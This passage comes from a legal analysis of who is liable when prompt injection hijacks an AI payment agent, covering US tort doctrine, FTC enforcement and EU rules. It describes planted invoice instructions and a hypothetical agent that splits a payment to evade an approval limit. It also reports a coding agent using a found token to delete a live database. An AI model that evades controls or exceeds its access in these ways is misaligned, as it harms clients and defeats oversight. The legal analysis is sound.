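California turns these principles into questions that a jury can answer. In Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the standard instruction on crimes by third parties, the defendant must prove that:

1. a third party committed a criminal or intentional act, if the parties dispute this;
2. the act came after the defendant's own conduct;
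3. the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit "this type of act".

In the escrow case, nobody would contest the first two points, so the defence would depend on the third. The developer would have the burden of proving it. If the evidence left the jury undecided about what a reasonable developer should have foreseen, the defence would fail.

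That burden varies by jurisdiction. Under Connecticut's model jury instruction, which does not bind the state's courts, the claimant must disprove the defence. A victim there would have to show that the theft was foreseeable, but the developer would hold much of the evidence, such as its internal test results.

The third element gives the developer a possible argument. "Likely" suggests more than a mere possibility, and a California appeals court has described the jury instruction as requiring "heightened foreseeability" before a defendant is liable for someone else's crime. (The same court, in *Collins v. Navistar*, refused to apply it to a claim that a product was defectively designed.) A developer might concede that a hidden instruction could fool its agent but still argue that any particular customer faced only a small chance of attack.

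The defendant could not argue that the theft was abnormal merely because ordinary people don't steal. A California court rejected that reasoning in 1970. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the companion instruction on other kinds of third-party misconduct, reproduces the passage. "Extraordinary" can describe an act that nobody would predict or one that no decent person would commit. Only the first meaning helps a defendant, because if the second did too, nobody would ever be liable for failing to guard against crime.

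### Hacked restaurants, a hijacked phone number and a stolen taxi

Hackers' crimes have not reliably shielded careless companies from liability. In 2017, hackers stole payment-card data from 762 franchised Sonic restaurants, and financial institutions sued Sonic for negligence. Sonic had required its franchisees to send transactions through systems it controlled. It had also given an outside technology supplier a login protected only by a password, and hackers used the supplier's credentials for more than six months. Sonic argued that it had no duty to guard against crime, that its suppliers were responsible for the weaknesses, and that the hackers' acts were an independent, superseding cause.

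The federal court in Ohio that heard *In re Sonic Corp. Customer Data Security Breach* (2021) refused to end the case at summary judgment. Applying Oklahoma law, it found enough evidence that Sonic's own choices had created a foreseeable danger, and left a jury to decide whether the hack was a superseding cause. The ruling is more useful to the escrow client than most data-breach decisions because it came after the parties had gathered evidence, and because the claimants were institutions seeking compensation for financial loss rather than physical harm. But the court did not find Sonic liable, and a jury could still have accepted the defence.

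In *Fraser v. Mint Mobile* (2022), a customer alleged that criminals used information from a breach at his phone company to take over his number (a SIM hijack) and steal his cryptocurrency. At the pleading stage, a federal judge in California did not accept that the thieves' crime had broken the causal chain. A hijacked phone number, like the planted invoice, lets a thief pass as someone a financial system trusts. But the phone company had a customer relationship with the victim, which the agent's developer does not have with the escrow client.

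*Snell* is more favorable to defendants, although the defendants in that case did not win. In December 2009, a taxi driver in Norwalk, Connecticut, left his cab unlocked in a high-crime area with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana took it for a joyride. The one driving nodded off, hit the car in front, drove onto the pavement to get away and struck Brenda Snell, whose treatment had cost millions of dollars by the time of the trial.

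The jury found that the driver had been careless, that a theft and an accident were foreseeable, and that the carelessness was a proximate cause of Snell's injuries. It then found that the accident fell outside the risk the driver had created, and the trial judge entered judgment for the defendants. Snell argued on appeal that only a deliberate attack could be a superseding cause, and that nobody had meant to hurt her.

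Connecticut's highest court disagreed with her on that point. In 2003 it had abolished the defence for cases where the later act was merely careless, because juries could divide the damages between the careless parties. State law does not let juries divide damages between a careless party and a reckless or deliberate one, so the court kept the defence for reckless crimes. But it ordered a new trial because the jury's answers contradicted each other. In Connecticut, if the defendant's carelessness proximately caused a harm, that harm cannot be outside the scope of the risk.

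A thief who plants instructions acts deliberately, so the escrow developer could raise the defence in Connecticut. The jury's confusion also shows how unpredictable these cases can be, since the same jurors thought that a bad accident in a stolen taxi was foreseeable but that this accident was not part of the risk. Jurors could likewise decide that somebody was bound to attack an AI agent, but that this thief's particular method was not part of the risk.

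### Is enabling a crime a wrong against the victim?

Goldberg and Zipursky think the newer Restatement's drafters asked the wrong question. They argue that carelessly making a crime easier does not by itself wrong the victim. They reject what the Stanford law professor Robert Rabin called "enabling torts", and argue that the drafters reached the same result by combining sections 19 and 34 with a broad idea of what it means to create a risk. If foreseeable risk were enough, they say, somebody who guaranteed a car loan for a friend prone to road rage would be liable to the people the friend ran over.

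Courts have often refused to hold defendants liable for harm that someone else later caused. They have rejected suits against phone makers by people injured by drivers using mobile phones. A US federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bomb made from its product. Canada's highest court held in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) that the hosts of a New Year's party owed no duty to a person whom a drunken guest later injured on the road. Owners who leave keys in their cars usually escape liability for a thief's bad driving. The Restatement's drafters counted about two states that barred such claims outright for each one that allowed them. In many of these cases, the later wrongdoing was easy to foresee.

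Goldberg and Zipursky would allow the escrow client to recover on one of three grounds:

| Ground of liability | When it applies | In the escrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The law treats the defendant and the wrongdoer as acting together, for example because one hired or helped the other | Does not apply, since neither the developer nor the firm was working with the thief |
| Concurrent negligence | The defendant's conduct was dangerous to the victim even without anybody else's wrongdoing | Arguable, if an honest mistake could have sent the money to the wrong account |
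| Affirmative duty | A special relationship obliged the defendant to protect the victim or control the wrongdoer | Strong against the firm and uncertain against the developer |

Concurrent negligence is more promising for the client than it may seem. A firm that lets an agent empty an account without confirmation endangers its clients' money even if no thief ever appears, because the agent may misread a genuine invoice and pay the wrong person. The client could make a similar argument about an agent that mistakes text it reads for instructions, since a harmless email can contain sentences that look like commands. The developer would reply that its failure to block hidden instructions mattered only because someone might hide them, so the risk was of someone else's crime, as it is when a shop sells a gun.

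According to Goldberg and Zipursky, the drafters reply that the search for a final cause was a fiction that let judges take cases away from juries. In the drafters' view, a jury can reflect the criminal's much greater guilt in how it divides the damages, without excusing the careless company altogether. Goldberg and Zipursky answer that the drafters never showed that judges were misusing their power, and that dividing damages cannot explain why a defendant wronged the claimant in the first place.

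Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger argument about the law in 2009, but later data-breach cases have weakened their position. *Dittman* based a duty on the creation of a risk, not on a special relationship. The *Sonic* court likewise pointed to what Sonic had done to create the danger, without requiring anything like an employer's duty to its staff. The fertiliser maker, like the gun makers in *Hamilton*, also had no control over its product after the sale, whereas the escrow firm still controlled the agent, and the developer may have too.

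Their objection is most persuasive when the defendant is the model developer. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model is about as remote from the escrow client as the fertiliser maker was from the occupants of a bombed building.

### How precisely must a developer foresee the attack?

Lawyers can make nearly any crime seem foreseeable by describing it broadly, or unforeseeable by describing it in full detail. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects litigation over AI agents to depend on this choice of description, with claimants describing the risk in general terms and defendants emphasising a chain of events that nobody had seen before. In the escrow case, the parties could describe the same theft in at least four ways.

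| Description of the theft | Reasons to have expected it | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal sends a false invoice | Businesses have received forged invoices for decades | Fails, though a court may find the description too broad |
| A criminal hides instructions in material that an agent reads | EchoLeak and repeated public warnings | Fails for an agent on sale in 2026 |
| A criminal puts text that people cannot see in an invoice to redirect a payment | The white text in *Elliott* and the hidden PayPal directions that researchers reported in April 2026 | Probably fails |
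| A criminal uses a new form of words that passes this agent's filter | Perhaps none before the first attack | Succeeds, if a court demands this much detail |

A court should choose the second or third description. California's jury instructions quote a 2013 decision which requires a defendant to be able to foresee only "the general character of the event or harm", not exactly how it will happen. Attackers constantly reword their instructions to get past filters. If each new wording counted as a new type of crime, a developer would escape liability for nearly every successful attack, because an attack the developer had anticipated in detail would probably have failed.

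Defendants have some support for a narrower description. In *Snell*, the Connecticut court said that the way a harm occurs matters greatly when a third party inflicts it on purpose. The danger that made the defendant's conduct careless must have included the kind of crime that took place, so it is not enough that the defendant should have expected somebody to lose money. Hidden instructions in an invoice meet that test if the developer was careless in letting outside text control payments. Bribing an employee to use the agent would probably not meet it, even though the client would lose the same sum from the same account.

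The defence also becomes stronger as the harm moves further from the original weakness. In a Connecticut case, a thief took a car with its keys inside, drove to a shop, robbed it and assaulted somebody there. The appeals court thought that bad driving by a thief might be foreseeable but that the robbery was not. By analogy, the escrow developer might be liable for money that its agent sent to the attacker, but not for a burglary that the attacker planned using a home address from the same client file.

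Under British law, which the *Wagon Mound* decision of 1961 still shapes, liability depends mainly on whether the kind of damage was foreseeable. A ship's crew in Sydney carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf and caught fire during welding work. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire, even though they could have expected the oil to foul the wharf. The decision would not help the escrow developer much, because theft is clearly a foreseeable kind of loss from software that makes payments.

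Abungu's own proposal concerns injuries, not stolen money. He imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient then dies. He proposes that judges deciding whether a duty exists should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend) or misuse. He argues that developers choose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, because those systems perform better, so they should not be able to use the unpredictability as a defence.

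That reasoning applies quite well to prompt injection, since a developer chooses to let a model read outside text and act on it in the same process. But Abungu would relax foreseeability only at the duty stage. He wants courts to keep examining the facts closely when they decide proximate cause, so that liability doesn't extend too far. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's approach would help the escrow client more. According to Abungu, Weil would hold developers liable at the proximate cause stage if they should have anticipated the general risk, even if they could not have anticipated the specific harm.

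*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reaches a similar result without giving AI special treatment. Herbosch disputes the common assumption that unpredictable software defeats ordinary rules of causation. He points out that courts already deal with uncertainty in medical negligence cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to proper treatment. Abungu reports that Herbosch would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. That seems right for manipulated agents. Their case is in one respect easier than Herbosch's general one, because a model's tendency to follow planted text is well known, though its exact output may be unpredictable.

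### A warning can help either side

There is plenty of evidence of that knowledge. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection, and urged organisations to limit the damage a manipulated system can do. OpenAI said the same month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. In its 2026 account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness in its own agents.

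A developer that has published such a statement has almost no chance of satisfying the third element of California's instruction, because it would have to tell a jury that it could not reasonably have foreseen a type of attack it had described to its own customers. An official warning has a wider effect because it bears on what every reasonable developer and deployer should have known, including those that published nothing. Neither type of warning proves that a defendant was careless, since a developer can foresee an attack, take every reasonable precaution and still fail to prevent it.

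The same document can also help the developer. If it included an instruction to the escrow firm never to let the agent pay a new account without human confirmation, and the firm switched confirmation off, the developer will argue that the firm caused the loss. Goldberg and Zipursky discuss a parallel case, in which a doctor's patient falls asleep at the wheel. Some courts require a doctor to tell a patient that a medicine may cause drowsiness, but few if any expect the doctor to take away the patient's car keys. The doctor's duty comes from knowing something that the patient doesn't, and a clear warning gives the patient that knowledge.

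A developer's warning would have the same effect only if it were equally useful. A firm learns almost nothing about hidden instructions in invoices from a line in the terms of service saying that AI can make mistakes. A warning is also much weaker if the developer's salespeople promoted the product as a way to pay bills without human involvement, or if the firm had no practical way to follow the advice. The client never saw the warning and had no say in how the firm configured the agent.

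The firm's carelessness would not easily become a superseding cause either. Under California's companion instruction, number 432, the developer would have to prove that the firm's conduct was highly unusual, that the developer had no reason to expect it, and that the harm was of a different kind from what the developer could have expected. Customers often ignore software warnings, and the loss would be the one the warning described. In Connecticut, since the 2003 decision, the firm's mere carelessness generally could not be a superseding cause, although a jury could give the firm a larger share of the fault.

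The warned firm is in a worse position than the developer. It owed the client a clear duty to protect the money, it knew about the danger and it could have held the payment. If the firm blamed the attacker, the client would need only to produce the warning. The firm's best defense would be that it had followed the developer's advice and the safeguard had failed anyway.

### When the agent does something nobody asked for

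A defendant may concede that the attack was foreseeable but argue that the agent's response was not. Suppose a firm's system holds any payment above $50,000 for a manager's approval. An attacker who doesn't know about the limit hides an instruction to send $500,000. The agent finds that the limit would delay the transfer, so it sends ten payments of $50,000 instead. Neither the attacker nor anyone at the firm told it to split the sum. The agent's developer argues that it could foresee planted instructions, but not that the agent would devise a way around the firm's controls.

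Since 1 January 2026, a California statute enacted as AB 316 has barred part of that argument. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm, which would include the model developer, the agent's developer and the escrow firm. None of them may argue in its defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The statute's definition of artificial intelligence covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, so it clearly includes an agent that makes bank transfers.

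Legislators were worried about this kind of gap. Tort liability generally depends on a human act, and defendants can escape it when the harm has an independent cause, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. An AI agent's decision might look like an independent cause. The law firm Baker Botts connects the ban to defendants' attempts to present AI tools as separate actors. For example, after Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

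Senators amended the bill to make clear that the ban leaves defendants free to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The escrow developer can therefore still blame the attacker, because an outsider's crime is a different explanation from an agent's autonomous choice, and can still try to prove everything in instruction 433. The statute also creates no new right to sue, so the client must still prove every element of negligence.

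Courts will have more difficulty with the ten payments. The developer cannot argue that it is excused because the agent split the sum on its own initiative, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen the splitting. Those can be the same argument in different words. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes autonomous systems as behaving in ways "that are not foreseeable to developers or deployers", which a defence lawyer could quote to a jury to support the claim that the splitting was unforeseeable.

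A sensible interpretation would let the developer use the evidence to show that it had taken reasonable care, but not to shift blame to the agent as an independent cause. To show care, the developer might prove that it had tested the agent extensively against spending limits and had never seen it split a payment. If the jury still found the developer careless, the agent's unexpected behavior should not excuse the developer, because an exception that allowed this would defeat almost all of the ban.

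The factual argument is also weak. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, a developer selling a payment agent that December can hardly claim that nobody expected agents to get around obstacles, though the claim would have been more plausible a few years earlier.

Outside California, a defendant can still argue that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, but ordinary principles make that argument difficult. The older Restatement allows for superseding causes other than human acts, such as natural forces, and section 34 refers to a force of nature or "an independent act". An agent that the developer built and the firm connected to its bank is not independent of either of them in the way that a thief or a flood is. Its decision to split the payment is better understood as part of how the harm occurred. Under the older Restatement, a defendant whose carelessness was a substantial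 factor in the harm generally cannot escape liability just because it did not foresee exactly how the harm would occur.

The firm faces the same rules as the developer. It "used" the agent, so in California it could not defend itself against its client's claim by arguing that the agent had acted by itself. It could argue that the attacker's crime ends its liability, subject to the same foreseeability test, and it could blame the developer for supplying an agent that evaded the payment limit. It probably could not ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent.

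## What data-breach enforcement counts as reasonable security

The escrow client must still prove that the developer or the firm took too few precautions, because foreseeing an attack does not make a company careless. No court has decided which precautions an AI agent needs. The closest guide comes from regulators, especially the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Since 2005 it has brought cases against companies whose poor security let hackers steal from their customers.

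The client cannot sue under the FTC Act, but the agency's standard affects private suits. The Maryland judge in the Accenture case found a duty of care in the Act's ban on unfair business practices, and an appeals court has traced the FTC's idea of reasonable security to negligence law.

### The test for an unfair practice

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined, and in the 1970s the agency stretched the word far enough to propose banning all advertising aimed at children. Congress responded by cutting off its funding, which shut it down for several days. In 1980 the FTC promised to concentrate on injury to consumers, and Congress wrote the resulting test into the Act in 1994. A practice can be unfair only if:

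1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A loss of $500,000 is plainly substantial. The first element also covers likely injury, so the FTC could in principle act over a flaw like EchoLeak, which no criminal is known to have used, if it showed that harm was likely.

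The second element depends on whose injury is at issue. The client may not have known that an agent had access to its money, so it could hardly have protected itself. The escrow firm, the developer's customer, could have required an employee to approve payments to new accounts, so the developer would argue that any loss to the firm was avoidable. That argument is weaker if the developer exaggerated the agent's security, because customers cannot avoid a danger the seller has told them is under control.

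Under the third element, a court weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. The labour an unattended agent saves counts in the developer's favour, but a brief hold on payments to unfamiliar accounts would lose very little of that saving.

Deception is a separate violation and is often easier to prove. The FTC must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, but it doesn't have to prove injury. A developer that falsely advertises an agent as immune to planted instructions could therefore break the law before anyone attacks the agent.

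### Wyndham: a hacked company can still be at fault

Hackers broke into the systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment details for more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued in 2012. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, that one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password, and that another hotel had connected to the company's network with an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. Wyndham allegedly learned of the second attack only after two months, when customers complained of fraudulent charges, and then found the same malware that the hackers had used in the first attack.

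In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. The Third Circuit found no reason or authority for that principle. It quoted section 449 of the Restatement (Second), under which a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. When Wyndham warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets over banana peels, the court replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many that 619,000 customers fell.

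Wyndham's better argument was that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. The court held that a company needs only enough notice to foresee that a judge might find its security inadequate under the cost-benefit test. Wyndham had ample notice, because the FTC had published a guide in 2007 that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption. In 2006 the agency had also accused CardSystems, a payment processor, of five failings that closely matched Wyndham's. It alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points, rather than an inadequate one.

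The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The court expressly left open whether Wyndham's security had been unreasonable, and no court decided the question, because the company settled that December.

### LabMD: an order too vague to enforce

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, fared better. Someone had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused, and the following year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

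An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD in 2015 because the agency had not proved that the company's security had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They held that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy and ordered LabMD to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme for at least twenty years.

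In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), the appeals court cancelled the FTC's order. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, but it objected to the remedy. A company that violated such an order could face a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation or per day, so it had to be able to tell what the order required. Tjoflat imagined a hearing at which the FTC's expert insists that a reasonable programme must include some measure and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The judge would find nothing in the order to settle the matter. If the judge required the measure anyway, the FTC could come back later and demand others.

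The escrow developer would gain little from this decision. A court awarding negligence damages makes a defendant pay for past conduct and doesn't direct how it runs its business afterwards, so the problem of x, y and z doesn't arise. Tjoflat also identified the common law of negligence as the source of the FTC's standard, which helps the client more than the developer.

The decision is more of a warning to regulators. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. An order about an agent would likewise be safer if it named a particular control, such as human approval for any payment to a new account. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* predicted that the ruling might lead the FTC to write more detailed orders, from which other companies would learn more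 about what the agency considers reasonable.

### GoDaddy and the Nomad bridge

In January 2025 the FTC alleged that GoDaddy, which hosts websites for other businesses, advertised "award-winning security" but did not use multi-factor authentication or monitor for threats. GoDaddy also failed to track its equipment, manage software updates or divide its network to contain an intruder, according to Mondaq's *FTC Action Against GoDaddy Reinforces Urgency of Strong Data Security Practices*. Attackers broke in several times between 2019 and 2022. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices* notes that this also put visitors to customers' websites at risk, because attackers could redirect them to malicious sites.

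The FTC announced its final order against GoDaddy on 21 May 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order with GoDaddy over data security failures* (2025). The order bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires it to run a comprehensive security programme. HostingAdvice's *FTC Enforces 20-Year Monitoring on GoDaddy for Security Compliance Failures* reports twenty years of monitoring.

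The second case resembles the escrow theft more closely, because the hackers took money. Illusory Systems operated Nomad, a "bridge" for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In June 2022 it released inadequately tested code with a serious flaw, and in August hackers used it to drain about $186 million, according to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Settlement With Crypto Firm Over Exploited Security Vulnerability*. About $100 million was still missing when the company settled. Illusory had promoted the bridge as "security-first". The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate process for managing vulnerabilities and no technology to limit users' losses during an attack, according to Briefly's *Nomad settles with the FTC over $186M cyberattack*.

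In December 2025, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Illusory, which agreed to set up a security programme and have independent assessors review it every two years. Illusory neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* reports that the order lasts ten years, which is shorter than many other recent orders.

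The settlement also requires Illusory to return the money it has recovered, but not to replace the rest of what the hackers took. Particle.news' *FTC Proposes Settlement With Nomad Operator After $186 Million Crypto Bridge Hack* puts the recovered amount at about $37.5 million, or a fifth of the stolen funds. A similar order against the escrow developer might make the next client safer, but this client would get nothing back unless someone first recovered money from the thief.

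### The same failings in an agent

The FTC made many of the same complaints in its cases against hotels, a laboratory, a web host and a cryptocurrency bridge. Most of these complaints have obvious counterparts for AI agents.

| Failing | Example from the FTC's cases | What it would look like in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw left open | Wyndham let a hotel connect with an operating system more than three years out of date | The developer knows that planted text can trigger a payment, but sells the agent without limiting what it can do after reading such text |
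| Excessive access | Wyndham did not adequately restrict outside suppliers' access to its network | The escrow agent can read any stranger's email and pay any account |
| No monitoring | Wyndham took two months to notice the second attack | Nobody records what the agent read before it paid, and a large payment to a new account raises no alert |
| No testing | Illusory released inadequately tested code | Nobody tries hidden instructions on the agent before launch or after a change of model |
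| False assurances | GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security" | Sales material claims that the agent can recognise and ignore any malicious instruction |

The comparison with data breaches is least exact for known flaws. A company has no good excuse for failing to replace an outdated operating system, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so a court could not reasonably require a developer to eliminate it. The court could still ask why the developer let an agent with a known weakness make large payments unsupervised.

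Excessive access is the easiest failing to prove, because a firm can restrict an agent's permissions without solving any research problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was looking for a way around a credential problem when it found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were also lost because they were stored too close to the database, and the whole accident took about nine seconds.

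PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the provider did not ask for confirmation. No outsider was involved, but an attacker who planted the same idea in a file could have used the same token. A jury is unlikely to accept written instructions to a model as a substitute for limits on its access.

The escrow firm and the developer would share responsibility for these failings. The firm chose the agent's permissions, the developer decided whether the product could hold a payment or record what the agent had read, and both could have tested the product.

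### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a manipulated agent, but on 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the inquiry to the companies' disclosures that agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites.

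On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

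At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, concludes that businesses will need detailed logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

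Ferguson's principle is harder to apply when an outsider manipulates the agent. The escrow firm's logs would also show a tool following instructions, but those instructions would have come from the thief. Treating the agent as a tool prevents the firm and the developer from blaming it. It doesn't establish that either was careless in letting a stranger give the agent orders, so the FTC would still have to apply the unfairness test.

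His record suggests he would be cautious about doing so. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that the supplier of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer means to use it illegally. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency cancelled its order against Rytr. An agent's developer would probably cite that decision. But the suspected wrongdoers in that case were Rytr's own customers, while here a stranger hijacked the agent of an innocent customer, the escrow firm.

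On the day of the Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC under him therefore seems more likely to pursue a developer for false claims about an agent's security than for weak security alone. Brinsa points out that the chairman's remarks are not law.

### Is the standard only hindsight?

Critics say the FTC invents its standard after a hack, when it lists everything the company failed to do and negotiates a settlement that no court reviews on the merits. *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), a law firm's alert, counted more than 50 such actions and described the targets as victims of cyberattacks. In a brief in the LabMD case, the policy groups ICLE and TechFreedom argued that the FTC had overlooked that section 5 is a consumer protection statute, not a data security rule. Boshell, in *The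 LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”*, thinks the court's decision casts doubt on whether the FTC can develop a concept of reasonable security case by case.

The critics are right that the settlements are a poor guide to what counts as reasonable security. A company may settle because litigation is expensive, and nobody then tests whether each missing precaution would have been worth its cost. Even the Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that such orders "were of little use" in working out what the law specifically required. When LabMD made the FTC prove its case before an administrative judge, the agency lost on the question of injury, not on the quality of LabMD's security.

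But negligence law also judges conduct in hindsight, as a jury in the escrow case would. The real weakness of a settlement is that nobody has challenged the FTC's evidence. A court should therefore treat a settlement as evidence that a precaution was known and available, and let both sides' experts argue about whether reasonable care required it.

The FTC's complaints also aren't pure hindsight, because they repeat similar allegations over many years. In 2006 the FTC accused CardSystems of failing to detect intruders or limit access between computers, and in 2025 it made similar allegations against GoDaddy. A business that connects an agent to its bank account in December 2026 can read these complaints before it does so.

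The FTC has set security requirements in advance for some businesses. Its Safeguards Rule requires financial institutions to control access to customer information, use multi-factor authentication and test their security regularly, with some exemptions for small firms. The rule covers companies that handle property closings, so it may well apply to the escrow firm. It protects information rather than money, but a firm that ignored those controls would have trouble claiming it had no notice of them.

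The objection is stronger when the dispute is about the model itself. For example, no FTC complaint establishes how many malicious instructions a filter should catch, and one successful attack does not prove that a filter was poor. On that point, the client would need expert evidence of what developers could have achieved when they sold the agent.

### State laws that reward a recognised framework

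Several states offer companies more certainty. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework listed in the statute. The list includes the Cybersecurity Framework and Special Publication 800-53, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. When a listed framework changes, businesses have a year to adapt.

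Utah created a similar defence in 2021, and Iowa did so in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects compliant businesses only from punitive damages. Since September 2025, Texas has given the same protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

Ohio's law would probably not help the escrow firm, because the defence applies to breaches of personal information and the thief took money. The defence also doesn't cover breach of contract, the client's most direct claim against the firm. If the agent had emailed client files to the attacker, the firm could raise the defence against a negligence claim. The parties would then argue about whether the firm's security programme adequately covered the agent.

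The established frameworks contain general controls that suit an agent, such as giving each account only the access it needs and keeping logs, but they were not designed for software that may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. NIST has started to add more specific guidance. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and it has been developing versions of the 800-53 controls for systems with one or more agents. In January 2026 it asked for public comments on agent security and named indirect prompt injection among the threats. In February it launched a standards initiative for agents.

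A firm cannot show that it conforms to a request for comments. NIST's work on 800-53 could matter most, because Ohio's statute already lists that publication, but a court would have to decide whether a supplement on agents counts as part of it. Until NIST finishes such controls and states recognise them, a firm could follow a listed framework and still run an agent that follows instructions from strangers.

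### Europe: the hacked company must prove its case

In 2019 hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and the data appeared online. One of those people sued for about €500, claiming to fear its misuse. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in December 2023 (case C-340/21).

The court held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must prove that its security was appropriate. To avoid paying compensation for damage caused by criminals, it must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that led to the damage. A person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can itself count as damage.

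An American claimant normally has to prove carelessness using evidence that is largely in the defendant's files. Under the GDPR, if an agent leaked a European client's personal file, the firm would instead have to justify the agent's permissions and safeguards. This rule is less useful when the attacker takes only money. The GDPR protects personal data and gives rights only to living people, so a company that lost its deposit could not rely on it.

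The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, which describes a hijacked agent well. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

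The listed uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A recruitment agent would therefore have to withstand hidden instructions in a CV. Paying invoices is not listed, so article 15 would probably not protect the escrow client even after 2027.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers a much wider range of software, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will have to decide how that requirement applies to an agent whose main weakness is publicly known and can't be fully fixed.

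## Which safeguards reasonable care would require of an agent

Since nobody can yet eliminate prompt injection, the escrow client has to identify a specific precaution that the developer or the firm left out and persuade a jury that it was worth its cost.

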